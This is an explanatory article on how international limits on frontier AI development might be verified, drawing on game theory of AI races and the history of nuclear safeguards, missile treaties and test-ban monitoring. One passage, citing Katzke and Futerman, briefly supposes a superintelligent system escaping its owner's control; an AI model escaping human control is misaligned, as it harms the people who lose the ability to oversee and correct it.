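# Verifying limits on AI development between rival powers, compared with nuclear arms control

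## What is a limit on AI development, and what does it mean to verify one?

A limit on AI development is a rule that restricts how far, how fast or by what means developers may build more capable artificial intelligence. Verification means checking whether the parties to an agreement follow it. Rivals need verification because a state that slows its own AI companies while a competitor secretly carries on loses ground and may gain little safety. Nuclear arms control is the best-known example of hostile powers checking each other's compliance, and many proposals for AI borrow from it. As of December 2026, the United States and China had a dialogue on AI but had not agreed on any limit or any way to verify one.

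### How developers build a frontier model

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Each model consists mainly of numbers called weights. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts their number at hundreds of billions to trillions. The weights are set during training, when a computer feeds the model a stretch of text, compares the model's guess at the next token (a word or piece of a word) with the token that follows, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the guess. As the model gets better at prediction over trillions of tokens, it also gains abilities such as translating and programming. Later stages of training reward it for completing tasks.

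All of this is arithmetic, and engineers give the size of a training run as a total number of operations, or FLOP. A common rule of thumb is

FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

because each token costs about two operations per weight when the model makes its guess and about four more when the computer works out the corrections. Take an invented model with 100 billion weights (10¹¹) and a training text of 10 trillion tokens (10¹³). The run comes to 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a six followed by 24 zeros. That is a realistic size: Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model of early 2025, at about 4 × 10²⁴.

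Developers do this work on AI chips, specialised processors that perform many operations at once. One chip performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 475 years for the invented run. Five thousand of them, wired together in a data centre, would need about five weeks. People in the field use the word "compute" for both this computing work and the capacity to do it. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), the biggest developers were approaching hundreds of thousands of chips by early 2025.

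When training ends, the developer has a file of weights. Running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write a program, is called inference. One answer takes very little compute, but serving millions of users takes a great deal. The same chips can do both training and inference, so a data centre full of AI chips may be training a new model or running an old one. The weights can be copied like any other file, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying for the training.

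Research ideas reduce the resources needed at every step. A better algorithm or better training data achieves the same ability with fewer FLOP, and a better chip design provides more FLOP for the same money.

### What a limit could restrict

Governments, companies and researchers have proposed limits at several points in this process:

- A cap on training forbids any run above a set number of FLOP, as in the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues wrote at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt work on AI far smarter than people.
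- A cap or register of chips obliges owners to report where their AI chips are, or forbids them to gather more than a small number outside monitored buildings.
- A pause at a level of capability stops developers once their models reach an agreed score, and Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, proposed common limits of this kind in November 2026, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported.
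- A restriction on research forbids or delays work on better algorithms, or on techniques that would help a developer escape inspection.
- A required test obliges developers to measure a model's dangers before they release it, and the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing in September 2026, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

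A cap on FLOP or chips limits the computation that goes into a model, but developers can still use that computation more efficiently. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects better data and algorithms to keep improving models even under a ceiling below the scale that developers commonly use. Scher and colleagues agree, so their draft combines its cap with restrictions on research. Most proposals also treat the limit as temporary, because a permanent one would forgo AI's benefits. Finke imagines the parties raising the ceiling in steps as they bring the risks under control. The older treaties he surveyed, which cover nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, offer little guidance on when to do so, and none specifies conditions under which the whole treaty ends.

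A pause at a level of capability avoids the trouble with inputs, but it needs a yardstick that gives the same reading in every laboratory. Pachocki suggested perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, alongside other measurements. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed to a snag. Laboratories usually calculate perplexity per token, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, cuts words into more tokens than OpenAI does. The formula shows why that matters. If a model assigns probability P to a whole text, then

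log-perplexity = −ln P ÷ number of tokens

Suppose two equally good models both have a numerator of 700. A laboratory that splits the text into 1,000 tokens reports 0.70, and one that splits it into 1,300 reports 0.54. Pachocki expects new transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, so by this measure the first laboratory would have just reached that range and the second would be well past it. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this distortion, provided everyone used the same test text.

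Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, called for slower gains in capability in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he thinks the most feasible agreement between the United States and its adversaries is a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. He thinks tests before release would be harder to agree on, and a "speed limit" on models that can build better versions of themselves harder still. Anthropic has since tried a small speed limit on itself. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research on making later ones more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. A foreign government would also struggle to check whether Anthropic followed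 the rule, because it covers what a company does with its own model on its own premises.

### Correct and complete

Some rules are much easier to verify than others. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) define verifiability as the extent to which states can determine whether other states are complying. They judge that, with a serious effort, states could be able to verify rules on AI work in data centres within a few years. They are much less hopeful about detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons, where the political obstacles are severe.

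Verification usually starts with declarations, in which each party reports what it has and what it does. In the nuclear case, states report the type, quantity, location and purpose of their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which then checks the reports independently (IAEA, *Safeguards Basics*). The agency calls this system safeguards.

A checker has to establish that a declaration is both correct (everything in it is true) and complete (nothing is missing). If a company declares one data centre with 20,000 chips and one training run below the legal ceiling, inspectors may confirm every figure and still know nothing about a second data centre in another province.

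The IAEA long concentrated on declared sites. After discovering undeclared material and activities in some states, it started a programme in 1993 to improve its checks for completeness, according to its glossary of safeguards terms. Its strongest finding, the "broader conclusion", now requires that it see no sign of diversion from declared stocks and no sign of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state. Completeness is still harder to show. NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the agency reached the broader conclusion for 75 of the 137 states that had accepted both the standard agreement and the additional protocol, which widens the agency's access. For 61 others, it could vouch only for the declared material because it had not finished evaluating whether there was anything else.

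Baker and colleagues adapt this scheme to AI as four questions. To check correctness, inspectors must ask whether the chips did the work that the owner reported, and whether that work, if honestly reported, obeyed the rule. To check completeness, they must ask whether the declared data centres also did large unreported jobs, and whether any data centres or scattered collections of chips went unreported. A cheat needs to get past only one of these checks and will pick the weakest. If inspectors would catch a false report nine times in ten but a hidden data centre only twice in ten, the chance of catching a sensible cheat is about two in ten. Baker and colleagues add that this estimate doesn't account for someone who cheats a little at each point.

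They also consider only large-scale work, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for several months. Inspection methods often depend on samples and estimates, so a small violation can fall within the margin of error. Checking small jobs would also mean intruding on smaller computer clusters and even consumer hardware.

On-site inspection serves both tasks. IAEA inspectors judge whether a state has accounted for its nuclear material and whether it is carrying on undeclared activities. But inspectors can go only where they have a right to go. Elsewhere, states rely on national technical means, which are satellites, sensors and other intelligence systems that they operate from outside the other side's territory. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts nuclear verification, which depends on physical measurements that trained experts can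 check against objective standards, with AI, where nobody has a comparable method for detecting a system's harmful behaviour before it happens. This contrast is fair for a model's behaviour, but it applies much less to the number of chips in a building, which is as physical a fact as the number of missiles in a silo field.

### Enforcement, and whether the rule helps

Verification ends with a finding, and enforcement is what the other parties do about it. In the nuclear system, different bodies handle the two. The IAEA's board can report a state's non-compliance to the UN Security Council, as a safeguards booklet from the US Department of Energy (2021) explains, and any penalty is then up to governments. For AI, Baker and colleagues list sanctions, export controls and a return to unrestricted development among the possible responses. Verification and enforcement can overlap. Engineers might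 build chips that run only approved work, which would both check a rule and enforce it. If a party turns inspectors away, the others may also treat the refusal itself as a sign of cheating and act on it.

Verifying that a developer followed a rule does not show that the rule makes anyone safer. Even if inspectors prove that a developer trained a model with less than the permitted number of FLOP, the model might still help someone make a weapon. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that models trained at their proposed ceiling will become more capable as algorithms improve. Baker and colleagues say that turning a policy aim into a technical rule that achieves it is an open problem.

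### Nuclear material and AI as objects of control

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found fairly broad agreement on how AI differs from nuclear technology. AI is partly intangible, private industry leads its development, and it changes so fast that institutions struggle to keep up. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models one consequence of that speed: if compute keeps growing during a pause, a secret project needs less and less time to reach the point where everyone else stopped.

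| | Nuclear material | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Physical or copyable | Physical; a thief leaves the owner with less | Chips are physical; anyone with access can copy weights and ideas |
| Detectable at a distance | Radioactive, and processing can leave traces | Chips are not radioactive; large data centres draw a lot of power, but their work is hard to see from outside |
| Civilian use | Mainly energy, medicine and research | Potentially most of the economy |
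| Who owns it | States held early control | Mostly private companies |
| How fast it changes | Slowly; the amount needed for a bomb is roughly stable | Quickly; the same number of FLOP buys a more capable model over time |

Hatz thinks the comparison is still useful despite these differences, because it helps to know when a nuclear method would fail for AI. Weights and ideas have no good nuclear counterpart, so much of the work on verification concentrates on chips, the part of AI that most resembles uranium.

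## Why do states and firms speed up even when they fear the result?

How much verification a limit needs depends on what each side would gain by breaking it. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) begin with this exchange and ask why coordination is hard if both men would rather slow down. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two standard answers, which imply different requirements for verification.

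### Assurance game or prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two rivals, A and B, each decide whether to hold back or race. The table gives A's payoff in invented units, where higher numbers are better. B's payoffs mirror A's.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10 | 0 |
| **A races** | x | 1 |

The important number is x, which A gets by racing while B holds back. If x is 2, A does best by copying B, because it gets 10 rather than 2 by holding back when B does, and 1 rather than 0 by racing when B does. Game theorists call this an assurance game or trust dilemma. It has two stable outcomes, both sides holding back or both racing, and both sides prefer the first. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses these payoffs for a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly every mental task.

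If x is 12, this is a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by racing, whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 1 each, although both could have had 10.

In the assurance game, A races only out of fear that B will. If A believes that B will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p to A and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is therefore better when p is above 1/9, or about 11%. Verification only has to raise A's confidence above that level, which is why Katzke and Futerman think that inspection could be enough even if it is far from perfect. The threshold depends on the payoffs, though. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, A would need to be more than 50% confident that B would hold back.

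In the prisoner's dilemma, A would cheat even if it were certain that B was complying, so confidence in B's compliance isn't enough to stop it. Cheating has to carry a penalty, and the most obvious one is B's return to the race. If d is the probability that B catches A in time to respond, A's average payoff from cheating is 12 − 11d, because A gets 1 if caught and 12 otherwise. That is less than the 10 A gets when both comply if d exceeds about 18%. If the winner takes nearly everything, so that the payoff from undetected cheating, x, is 100 instead of 12, d has to exceed about 91%. If B finds out but cannot respond, A still gets the full payoff from cheating.

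The speed of verification therefore matters as much as its accuracy. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), an agreement that relies on verification alone would be unstable if states believed that a sudden breakout could decide the race. With checks in nearly real time, however, a cheating state might have only hours to complete a decisive move. Gan finds that both countries gain from mutual restraint, but each is still tempted to advance in secret, and racing by both remains a stable outcome.

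Writers on AI disagree about which game describes the AI race. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the arms race between states as a prisoner's dilemma. In its formula, a state's security equals its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so a state that pauses alone always loses. That conclusion is built into the formula, which has no term for a disaster that hits both sides. Katzke and Futerman include such a disaster. In their version, x is small because a state that wins the race may lose control of the AI it has built.

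Fudenberg and Koh show that the size of the risk can determine whether a firm keeps going regardless of its rival or stops if its rival does. In their model, two firms advance a technology until they choose to stop, and each step raises the risk of a disaster that ends all profits for both. Roughly, if one more month of development would raise a firm's later profits by 3% and carries a 1% chance of disaster, the firm continues whatever its rival does. If the chance is 5%, it stops, provided the rival stops too. In the model, both firms know the true risk, but real governments and companies disagree about it. Even an accurate count of every chip will not persuade the side that thinks the risk is lower that it ought to stop.

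Even when the risk is high, whether firms stop depends on transparency and trust. Both may race until disaster strikes if each learns too slowly that the other has stopped, or if each thinks it too likely that its rival will never stop. Better monitoring does not always help at first. When trust is middling, faster detection means each firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first, and an early stop by both becomes stable again only when detection is fast enough.

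### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early and much-cited model of a race in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

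Take the case in which nobody knows any team's capability, not even their own. All n teams choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e to it. But the cut also makes disaster more likely if it wins, which costs it ε/n. Teams keep cutting until the gain and the cost balance, at

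s = μ ÷ (e × n)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. More teams and more enmity both push s down. A large μ pushes it up, because differences in skill then matter more and a team gains little by skimping.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the cases in which each team knows its own capability and in which everyone knows everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

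| Teams | Enmity | μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

These figures are illustrations of the model, not forecasts. Extra teams raise the risk in most cases, but not when teams know only their own capability and μ is high. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more competitors. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a newer model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that supports the main result, because a more fragmented industry shifts resources towards speed.

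Less intuitively, complete ignorance is always safest. When there is some information, knowing the rivals' capabilities lowers the risk in the first row and raises it in the last.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, revised this result by adding luck. In the older model the highest score always wins. In theirs, a lead of size k gives a chance of winning of

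1 ÷ (1 + e^(−mk))

where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718 and m measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.5 wins 62% of the time if m is 1, and more than 99% of the time if m is 10. Public information turns out to be riskier than private information only when m is high (above about 6 in the example they plot). It has two opposite effects. States that find themselves far apart compete less, while states that find themselves neck and neck cut their precautions to get ahead. When small leads count for little, the calming effect wins.

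This matters for verification because inspections can reveal how close rivals are. Showing that a feared rival is far behind may calm a race, but showing that two rivals are almost level could make it worse if a small lead would be decisive. Inspectors could reduce that danger by reporting only whether each party kept the rule, without revealing how good its models are.

Experiments with people have begun to test such ideas. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game of many rounds in which unsafe play always earns more points in the current round but builds up a risk of losing everything. Two players who always play safe expect 59 points each. Two who always play unsafe expect 68 points each multiplied by their chance of avoiding the loss, so they do worse than the safe pair only if the risk exceeds about 13%. As the title states,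 falling behind drove players towards unsafe choices.

### What pushes firms

A company that slows down alone loses business. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn), in *“裁判”不想给阿莫迪吹暂停* (2026), describes a hypothetical AI company that delays a release by three months for more safety tests while a competitor launches its next model a week later. In this scenario, software developers move to the competitor's tools, corporate customers leave and investors lose confidence.

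Investors also put pressure on firms to move fast. The heads of the leading American laboratories called for a slower pace in September 2026, and AI stocks fell that week. Martin points out in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing at the time to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that safety concerns would delay his company's listing. Martin adds that AI investment may reach 2.5% of American output in 2027, so a slowdown would hurt far more people than just the companies' shareholders.

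In July 2026, staff of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that now has 1,171 signatures. The signatories include Amodei, Pachocki, and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta's AI division. They warn that AI may soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to control the results. They say each company and each country faces "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing this work. They do not ask anyone to slow down yet, as Stan (2026) noted in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. Anthropic and OpenAI have officially endorsed the statement.

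The chief executives went further on 12 September, when the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Martin thinks the companies see their position as "a kind of prisoner's dilemma", in which neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. But a company that would slow down if it had that assurance is in an assurance game, not a prisoner's dilemma. If the executives mean what they say, verification could provide much of what these firms need to slow down, and the penalties could be fairly light.

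Some of them may not mean it. Offering to stop if everyone else stops carries no risk while nobody can arrange it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives create a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is currently winning, and a leader has more to gain than its rivals from a rule that keeps everyone in place. The statement is also weak evidence about Chinese developers, since the employers Stan names are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

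### What pushes states

Governments care about market share too, but their larger fear is that a rival will turn an AI lead into military power. Commercial and military races are hard to separate in practice. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), which draws on role-playing games about the future of AI, describes races between companies acting alone, between state-backed companies, and directly between states. In most of the games, states raced through their companies. A company may therefore want to slow down while its government wants it to hurry.

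That is roughly what happened in the United States in 2026. Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026) reported that Donald Trump answered the laboratories' appeal by warning that tighter safety rules could give China an edge. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission had gone further in 2024, according to Katzke and Futerman, when it advised Congress to fund a programme like the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. The programme's goal would be to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Katzke and Futerman add that this advice had not yet had much influence by the end of 2024, when the main American aim was a broad technological lead over China.

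China's published plans have a different emphasis. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, described them in testimony to a US House committee. The 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan and the more recent "AI Plus" initiative aim to bring AI into manufacturing, health care, science, education and government. The latest Five-Year Plan prioritises robots and calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American export controls, especially those on semiconductors. Chan adds that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for attack and defence.

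Two governments can end up racing even if neither wants a fight. In a security dilemma, one state's steps to protect itself make another feel less safe, and the other's response then seems to confirm the first state's fears. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* argues that in AI, too, one side's sensible hedging can look like aggression to the other.

A state that exaggerates its progress to discourage a rival can make the rival speed up. In October 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". Emery-Xu and colleagues explain that he hoped the Americans would think themselves hopelessly behind and give way. But the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by 1959, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961, when the Americans learned the truth, they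 had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

Reliable inspection in 1958 would have exposed the bluff, and this is the best argument for verification in the missile story. But most of the American build-up came after 1961, so the false estimate cannot fully explain it.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also describe a case of the opposite effect. The United States gave its satellite programme a low priority until October 1957, when the Soviet launch of Sputnik showed that its rival was slightly ahead. It then sped up and reached orbit four months later. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases show that both effects can occur, but not how often.

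### Is there really a race?

Some critics think the story of a race is wrong, or at least too simple. Chan told the House committee that China's policymakers want to use AI widely and are not aiming for AGI. In his view, China is running "several different AI races", in efficiency, adoption and physical uses such as robots. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to invest over $53 billion in three years, while four American companies planned to spend about $650 billion in 2026 alone. This gap fits Chan's view, but it also fits a China that would like to race for AGI and cannot get the chips. Chan himself notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about AGI. He also likens China's effort to make its own chips to the Manhattan Project, though those chips would be useful for both wide adoption and AGI.

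Other critics object to the term "arms race" because AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a missile. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks what a country would be leading in, by how much and for how long. He sees no clear reason why a slightly better model should outweigh factories, energy, engineers and allies. The argument that America must be first also assumes that some AI could give one superpower a decisive strategic advantage, a premise that *counter considerations on ai arms races* makes explicit. Katzke and Futerman accept that this may be false for ordinary AI. If AI spreads gradually through the economy, other states can keep up and being first is worth much less, so x in the payoff table would be small.

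This objection weakens the case for racing, but it also implies that verification is harder, because a technology that every industry uses is difficult to limit without inspecting every industry. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers from Perry World House, concludes that traditional arms control is poorly suited to AGI. Katzke and Futerman agree that it is a poor fit for AI in general, but think states could single out a superintelligence project because it would need the very largest data centres.

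Katzke and Futerman mainly argue that racing harms the racer, even if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. A rival that expected such an advantage might attack the data centres before the project was finished. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its owner if it escaped control. And the few people in charge of it could overpower their own country's democratic institutions.

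A hypothetical example shows how a government that knows the danger might still race because it doesn't trust its rival to hold back. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese dominance. If the United States considers both outcomes equally bad, it will build. Verification could change that decision by lowering its estimate of China's chances from 20% to below 10%.

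Amodei has argued for a modest limit because, as ABC News reported, he thinks slowing AI development from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage. He compares this to treaties that capped missiles while leaving each side its deterrent. Whether he is right depends on how much a rival could gain by ignoring the limit for a few months.

### Telling a real race from a perceived one

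A side that wrongly believes it is in a race can still build the weapon. Albert Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. For AI, the most useful evidence would be about how far along each side actually is and how it reacts to the other.

Chan put Chinese models several months or more behind American ones in April 2026. That gap is small enough to worry Washington, but it is weak evidence of Beijing's aims. If China were really racing to build AGI, it would give a growing share of its scarce chips to a few very large training projects, even if that left fewer for the factories and services that its official plans favour. If each government raises spending after the other's advances and eases off when the other falls behind, they are responding to each other. If American companies keep the same pace whether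 Chinese models are three months behind or twelve, competition at home is probably the stronger cause of their speed, and an agreement among those companies would slow them more than a treaty with China.

A government's consent to inspection of its own largest data centres, in return for the same access abroad, would be the hardest evidence to fake that it sincerely wants a limit. A state that wants a secret lead has good reason to refuse. But a refusal would prove little, because a state that sincerely wants a limit may also fear what foreign inspectors would learn.

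## How were nuclear limits verified, and how well did it work?

When the Soviet Union agreed to the first limits on long-range missiles in 1972, it refused to let foreign inspectors in because it expected them to spy, so each side counted the other's missiles by satellite. By the end of the 1980s, it had let thirty Americans live beside one of its missile factories and check what left the gates.

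*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews more than fifty years of efforts to verify promises by states without nuclear weapons never to build them, limits on American and Soviet (later Russian) weapons, and bans on nuclear tests.

### Accounting for uranium and plutonium

Almost every state without nuclear weapons belongs to the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which requires such states to accept safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency tracks uranium and plutonium because weapon-usable material is the hardest part of a bomb to get. Both are also unusually easy to track because they are fairly rare and give off radiation.

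To check a state's declaration, inspectors count containers, weigh them, point radiation detectors at them and send samples to laboratories. They also compare each building with its declared floor plan. Tamper-evident seals and cameras do much of the monitoring between visits. If the seal on a store is intact and the recordings show that nobody went in, the last count is still valid.

A state that wants to cheat can swap real fuel for dummies, falsify its records, or borrow material from another plant while the inspectors are there. Random checks make all of this risky. Suppose the state wants to steal 8 kg of plutonium from a store of 200 cans that hold 1 kg each. If it empties 8 cans, inspectors who quickly check 50 at random have about a 90% chance of picking at least one empty can. If it takes 100 grams from each of 80 cans, a quick check might miss the loss, but inspectors who precisely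 measure 5 cans at random have a 92% chance of including at least one of the 80. According to Baker, the agency aims for a 90–95% chance of detection for the most sensitive material.

The 8 kg in this example is a "significant quantity", which the IAEA defines as roughly the amount of material at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. The agency also estimates how long a well-prepared state would need to turn each material into bomb parts, and uses these times to set its timeliness goals for how soon it should detect a theft.

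| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Usual interval between checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from other pure forms | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from other pure forms | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg or 25 kg, as above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
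| Uranium below 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 12 months |

The interval between inspections is sometimes longer than the time a state would need to make weapon parts. A state that took plutonium metal the day after a monthly visit could finish the parts before the next one, although it would still have to assemble the weapon. Baker also cites critics who think the significant quantities are two to eight times too high and that modern enrichment has made the timetable obsolete.

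At plants that handle powders and liquids, inspectors cannot simply count items. They balance the books instead, and the gap between the books and the measured stock is called material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

A hypothetical plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 1,000 kg and ships 980 kg, so it should have 520 kg left. If inspectors measure 514 kg, the MUF is 6 kg, which could be theft, residue in the pipes or measurement error. With a typical measurement error of 10 kg, or 1% of what the plant received, even the theft of a full significant quantity would not stand out. Inspectors at such plants therefore rely heavily on cameras, seals and frequent, smaller material balances. At a power station, where the fuel comes in countable assemblies, MUF should be zero.

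### Iraq before 1991, and the Additional Protocol

All of these methods start from what a state has declared. Iraq had joined the NPT, and inspectors visited its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year. They found the declared material in order. But after Israel bombed a reactor there in 1981, Iraq set up a secret programme to enrich uranium. One method used huge electromagnets to separate the isotopes, a technique the United States had used for its first bomb and then dropped as inefficient. Some of the secret work took place in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited.

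Iraq also planned to use material that inspectors did check. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it started a crash programme to make a single bomb from the highly enriched fuel in its research reactors. Inspectors visited every six months, so Iraq could hope to make substantial progress before anyone noticed. The American-led bombing of January 1991 interrupted the work.

Iraq's nuclear weapons programme came to light only because Iraq lost the Gulf War. The UN Security Council then ordered Iraq to give up the programme and open its sites to inspectors. In June 1991, Iraqi guards fired warning shots as inspectors photographed lorries carrying away the enrichment equipment.

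Baker lists experts' explanations for the gap in the original agreements of the early 1970s. Negotiators assumed that intelligence agencies would find and report secret plants, and that most states could not build the whole chain of plants on their own. They also thought governments would never accept inspectors with wide powers. The assumption about intelligence agencies proved false in Iraq. The IAEA was also partly at fault, since it later concluded that its existing agreements already allowed some stronger measures, such as testing for traces of nuclear material.

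The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could not do everything it needed to under its existing powers, so in 1997 it adopted a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, that would give it new ones. A state that accepts the protocol must also report its uranium mines, its factories for centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) and its nuclear research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice. They can also ask to go almost anywhere else in the country and wipe surfaces with a cloth to collect particles of uranium or plutonium. If the state says it cannot let them into a place, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy them in another way, for example at a neighbouring site.

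The protocol is voluntary, and inspectors still depend on others to tell them where to look. Baker concludes that most leads on secret sites come from national intelligence agencies. Other governments have little reason to trust an agency's tip, which may be biased or forged, but a sample collected by an inspector is much harder to dismiss.

### Counting missiles

Satellites were enough to verify the agreements of 1972 because missile silos and submarines are large and take years to build. Both sides promised not to interfere with each other's satellites and not to hide weapons from them. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, found ten promises not to interfere and seven not to conceal in a database of 33 treaties, all in treaties between two parties.

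The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. Satellites alone could not verify the ban because they cannot see inside a missile or a factory. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk had assembled one of the banned missiles, the SS-20, and still made a permitted one that looked much like it. So American inspectors watched the factory's exits for thirteen years, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The inspectors never went inside, but a monitored fence ensured that anything large enough to hold a banned missile left through a few gates, where they measured it, weighed it or, when necessary, X-rayed it.

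The START I treaty of 1991 extended inspections to long-range weapons. New START, which followed in 2011, capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each side told the other where its weapons were and could make up to 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at other declared sites. At a missile base, inspectors picked a missile, and their hosts opened it and showed them the warheads under soft covers, so that they could count the warheads without learning their design.

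This worked because each declaration was detailed enough to disprove. If a state secretly put extra warheads on half of its missiles, the chance that ten random checks would all miss them was about one in a thousand. But inspectors visited only declared sites, so states still relied on satellites and spies to find hidden missiles. New START also dropped the monitors at factory gates, which negotiators considered expensive and not very useful.

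### Listening for tests

A nuclear explosion shakes the ground and can release radioactive particles that drift across borders, so other states can detect one without entering the country. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty created a worldwide network of about 300 stations to do this. Some record vibrations in the ground, others detect sound waves in the sea or the air, and the rest sample the air for radioactive particles.

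Analysts locate an explosion from the times its waves arrive at different stations. If a wave travels at 8 km a second and reaches one station ten seconds before another, the source is 80 km closer to the first. Analysts combine several such differences to find the location. To trace airborne particles to their source, they run a model of the winds backwards.

The network is working, but the treaty has never come into force because several states that must ratify it have not done so. On-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty is in force, and each would need the votes of 30 of the 51 members of its executive council.

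### The record

Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest version of each verification system. For non-proliferation, that version is safeguards with the Additional Protocol. For missiles, it is verification under the INF Treaty, START I and New START. For nuclear tests, it is the network of monitoring stations, which detected all six of North Korea's known explosions.

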